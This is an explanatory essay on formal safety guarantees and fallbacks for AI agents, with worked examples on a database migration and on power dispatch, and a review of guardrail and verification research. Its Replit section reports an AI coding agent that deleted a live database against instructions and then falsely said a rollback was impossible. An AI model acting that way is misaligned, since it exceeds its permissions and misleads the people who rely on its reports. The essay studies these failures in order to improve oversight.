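Undiscovered software flaws raise the same difficulty. A model can't include flaws that nobody has found, but a verifier can reject every command it can't prove harmless, though this means rejecting many useful ones. If parts of the software are proved correct, the verifier can reject fewer useful commands. In the helicopter trials of an earlier US programme, which Ammann cites, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of Dalrymple's ideas for ARIA's new direction was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

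#### "Every safety method assumes something"

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Explicit beliefs are easier to question. An inspector who sees "deceleration at least 5 m/s²" in a certificate can ask what happens on ice. If a network had learned the same assumption from dry-weather data, the inspector would have no written statement to question.

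However, only the assumptions that someone writes down become explicit. If the database model omits automatic emails, it contains no line stating that emails don't matter, so an auditor who reads every line may still miss the problem. The reply shows that rival methods must also justify their assumptions, but it doesn't make those assumptions easier to justify.

The kind of guarantee on offer assumes that the world model is correct, and a runtime monitor checks for evidence that it isn't. The second commenter also says that monitoring would be pointless if a system really had a guarantee, but that is wrong for this kind of guarantee.

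#### "Dangerous plans imply good models"

In the third and most ambitious reply, Dalrymple and colleagues start from the point that many feared scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. They infer that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

An attacker and an approver need different models. Someone certifying that a house is secure has to know about every unlocked window, but a burglar needs only one and can find it without a model by trying each window in turn. Reliable success often comes from correcting mistakes along the way, while a certificate for an irreversible action must be right before the first attempt.

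The AI's knowledge may also sit in a network that nobody can inspect, which would put it at level 0 or 1. And the argument covers only deliberate plans, not harm caused by a bad model, as when an agent deletes a database by mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a related argument that is harder to dispute. If no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does. This gives someone approving plans a reason to refuse some of them.

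### Where the ε would come from

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how a guarantee can account for errors in the model. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, and a proof shows that a policy meets its specification according to the model. Then the policy should meet it in the real world with probability at least

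> (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

The arithmetic of compounding risk is familiar from chance constraints. What is new here is that *ε* describes the model's own chance of being wrong. The table gives the result for 1,000 steps, along with the number of error-free test steps needed to support each *ε* with 95% confidence, if the tests are independent and resemble the real plan:

| *ε* per step | Guaranteed chance of safety over 1,000 steps | Error-free test steps needed |
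|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | about 3 million |

Three million test steps are feasible for a warehouse robot that repeats the same few movements, but not for a migration that a company performs once. Even where extensive testing is feasible, the planner chooses the steps, and it may favour those for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

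The formula also requires *ε* to be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. A low error rate at each step considered alone isn't enough, because dependent errors can still guarantee a failure somewhere in the plan.

An effect nobody has thought of is worse still. If tests of a database model check only the rows, they will find no errors in the emails, and would seem to support a very small *ε* even though the model is wrong on every run.

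### Proofs have become easier than evidence

Much of the early scepticism was about the effort proofs took, since formal verification used to require highly specialized human labour even for simple programs. AI systems now prove hard theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A short, trusted program can check a formal proof regardless of how the AI found it.

That makes the proof easier, but it doesn't help people choose *W* or find evidence that the real world lies in it. Ammann's thesis acknowledges that as verification scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully.

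A stronger prover can make a bad model more dangerous. Suppose a world model contains both the claim that the backup server is always available and the claim that it is offline on Sundays. Any statement follows logically from a contradiction, so a prover can certify any plan for a Sunday. The proof checker will accept the proof because every step is valid.

AI can also help gather evidence. It can search a company's code for automatic emails, look for contradictions in a model, and propose cases where a plan would fail. But someone or something has to try restoring last night's backup to find out whether it works, because that depends on a particular set of disks.

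### Migrating a customer database

Suppose an agent asks for approval to move a shop's customer database to a new format overnight. Its fallback is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the data taken just before the move. The safe state is the shop running on correct data in the old format, and the fallback must reach that state within two hours.

For the restoration to count as a fallback, all of the following must be true:

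| Condition | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The snapshot is complete, including uploaded files and encryption keys kept elsewhere | An inventory compared with a restored copy |
| The agent can't delete or alter the snapshot | Separate credentials, and a failed attempt to delete it using the agent's own |
| The restoration works and is fast enough | A timed rehearsal on separate machines |
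| The old software still runs on the restored data | The shop's usual tests, run on the rehearsal copy |
| Customers' orders since the snapshot are not lost | A pause on new orders, or a log from which to replay them |
| No emails or payments have gone out in the meantime | A network block, tested before the migration |

A rehearsal may show that the fallback doesn't exist. If the snapshot holds two terabytes and the system restores 200 megabytes per second, copying alone takes nearly 2 hours and 47 minutes. The approver then has to find a faster method or persuade the shop to accept a longer outage.

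Restoring the snapshot also erases whatever customers did after it was taken, including placing orders. If the shop takes 50 orders a minute and discovers a fault 40 minutes after the snapshot, restoring it would lose 2,000 orders, unless the shop had kept a log.

Payments are worse, because restoring the database can increase the damage. Suppose the new software refunds 300 customers by mistake. The restored database has no record of these refunds, so if some of those customers were owed one anyway, the old software may pay them again. The shop's records also now disagree with the bank's, and restoring the shop's data can't change the bank's records.

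The approver can prevent most of these effects instead of predicting them. The network block stops any forgotten piece of software from sending an email, as long as all of that software's traffic has to pass through the block. This closes part of the open world for a few hours, and someone can test one barrier instead of trying to predict a long list of possible effects.

The shop eventually has to reopen, and the snapshot then gradually stops being a fallback, so the approval should end when the shop reopens. Before then, the approver needs a different fallback, such as keeping the old database up to date alongside the new one.

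Checking each command separately is not enough either. Deleting old backups to free disk space may be routine, and so may migrating a database that has a backup, but deleting the backups just before the migration removes the fallback. Armesto and Kolb make the general point that a sequence of individually authorized steps can be unacceptable as a whole. Their rules for whole sequences cover, among other things, which steps a rollback depends on. Recursive feasibility applies here too, since a fallback must still exist after every step.

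### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

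So a fallback existed, but the agent's account of it was wrong. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would not have used the most direct way to recover. Before a migration, it would be more dangerous for an agent to claim that a rollback works when it doesn't, because an approver might accept the plan on that basis. Testing the restoration independently of the agent would catch either mistake.

The instruction to change nothing was also not enforced, since the agent still had the access to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never be possible and that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. That separation would have protected the data even if the agent had misunderstood its instructions.

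### Dispatching power

Certifying a plan is much easier when the list of relevant things is nearly complete, as it is when a grid operator plans the next hour of power dispatch, which means deciding how much electricity each plant should produce. Operators know which large plants and lines they have, how much each can produce or carry, and the physical laws that connect them.

Suppose the largest plant produces 1.2 GW and may fail without warning. A battery can replace its output immediately, and gas plants can take over after 20 minutes. The battery must always hold at least 400 MWh, because supplying 1.2 GW for 20 minutes takes that much energy. An AI planner that sells power from the battery in the evening can be certified against this one failure by checking that the charge never falls below 400 MWh, provided that the battery, the gas plants and the lines between them work as stated.

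| | Database migration | Power dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to include | Any software or person that reacts to the data | Mostly equipment in the operator's inventory |
| Usual size of a failure | Hard to bound | Limited by the largest plant or line |
| Evidence from experience | One rehearsal of a unique job | Years of measurements and past failures |
| Is stopping safe? | Often, if nothing has left the system | No, because stopping means a blackout |

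The database has the advantage in the last row. A backup controller for the grid can't halt, so it has to keep balancing supply and demand until the operators recover.

The grid isn't fully closed either. Dalrymple's thesis lists keeping network models up to date, for example by adding new rooftop solar panels, as a separate task. A cyberattack could also switch off several plants at once, and a battery sized to cover the loss of one would run out too soon.

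### Steering agents to recovery

Most safety checks on language-model agents block any proposed output they classify as unacceptable. Blocking is a fallback only if doing nothing is safe. For example, if an agent has withdrawn stock from one warehouse but not yet recorded it in another, stopping there can leave the stock unaccounted for.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a control problem. Its guardrail uses the AI model's latents to predict whether an action will lead to harm later, and replaces risky actions with safer ones. It is trained by reinforcement learning, much like Nakamura and colleagues' filter for the bag of sweets. In simulated driving and online commerce, the guardrail steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their task performance.

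The results support replacing refusal with recovery, at least where a simulator can reproduce the consequences. But someone had to decide beforehand that collisions and bankruptcy were the failures to avoid. There is no reason to expect a guardrail trained this way to predict a kind of harm missing from both its simulator and its training signal, and a learned prediction of future harm does not certify that a fallback exists.

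*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) starts instead with a domain that a human expert has described in full. Agents may only propose changes, and a central program accepts only those that preserve every invariant (a condition that must always hold). Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker has manipulated the agents.

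Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one plans to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget on its own. If the agents act separately, they can overspend by $5,000, but a central program that tracks the total will refuse the second purchase.

The proof doesn't establish that the invariants are well chosen or that information from outside is accurate. If the central program has approved $95,000 of purchases against a $100,000 budget and a forgotten subscription renews for $10,000, its ledger still satisfies the invariant, but actual spending is $5,000 over budget.
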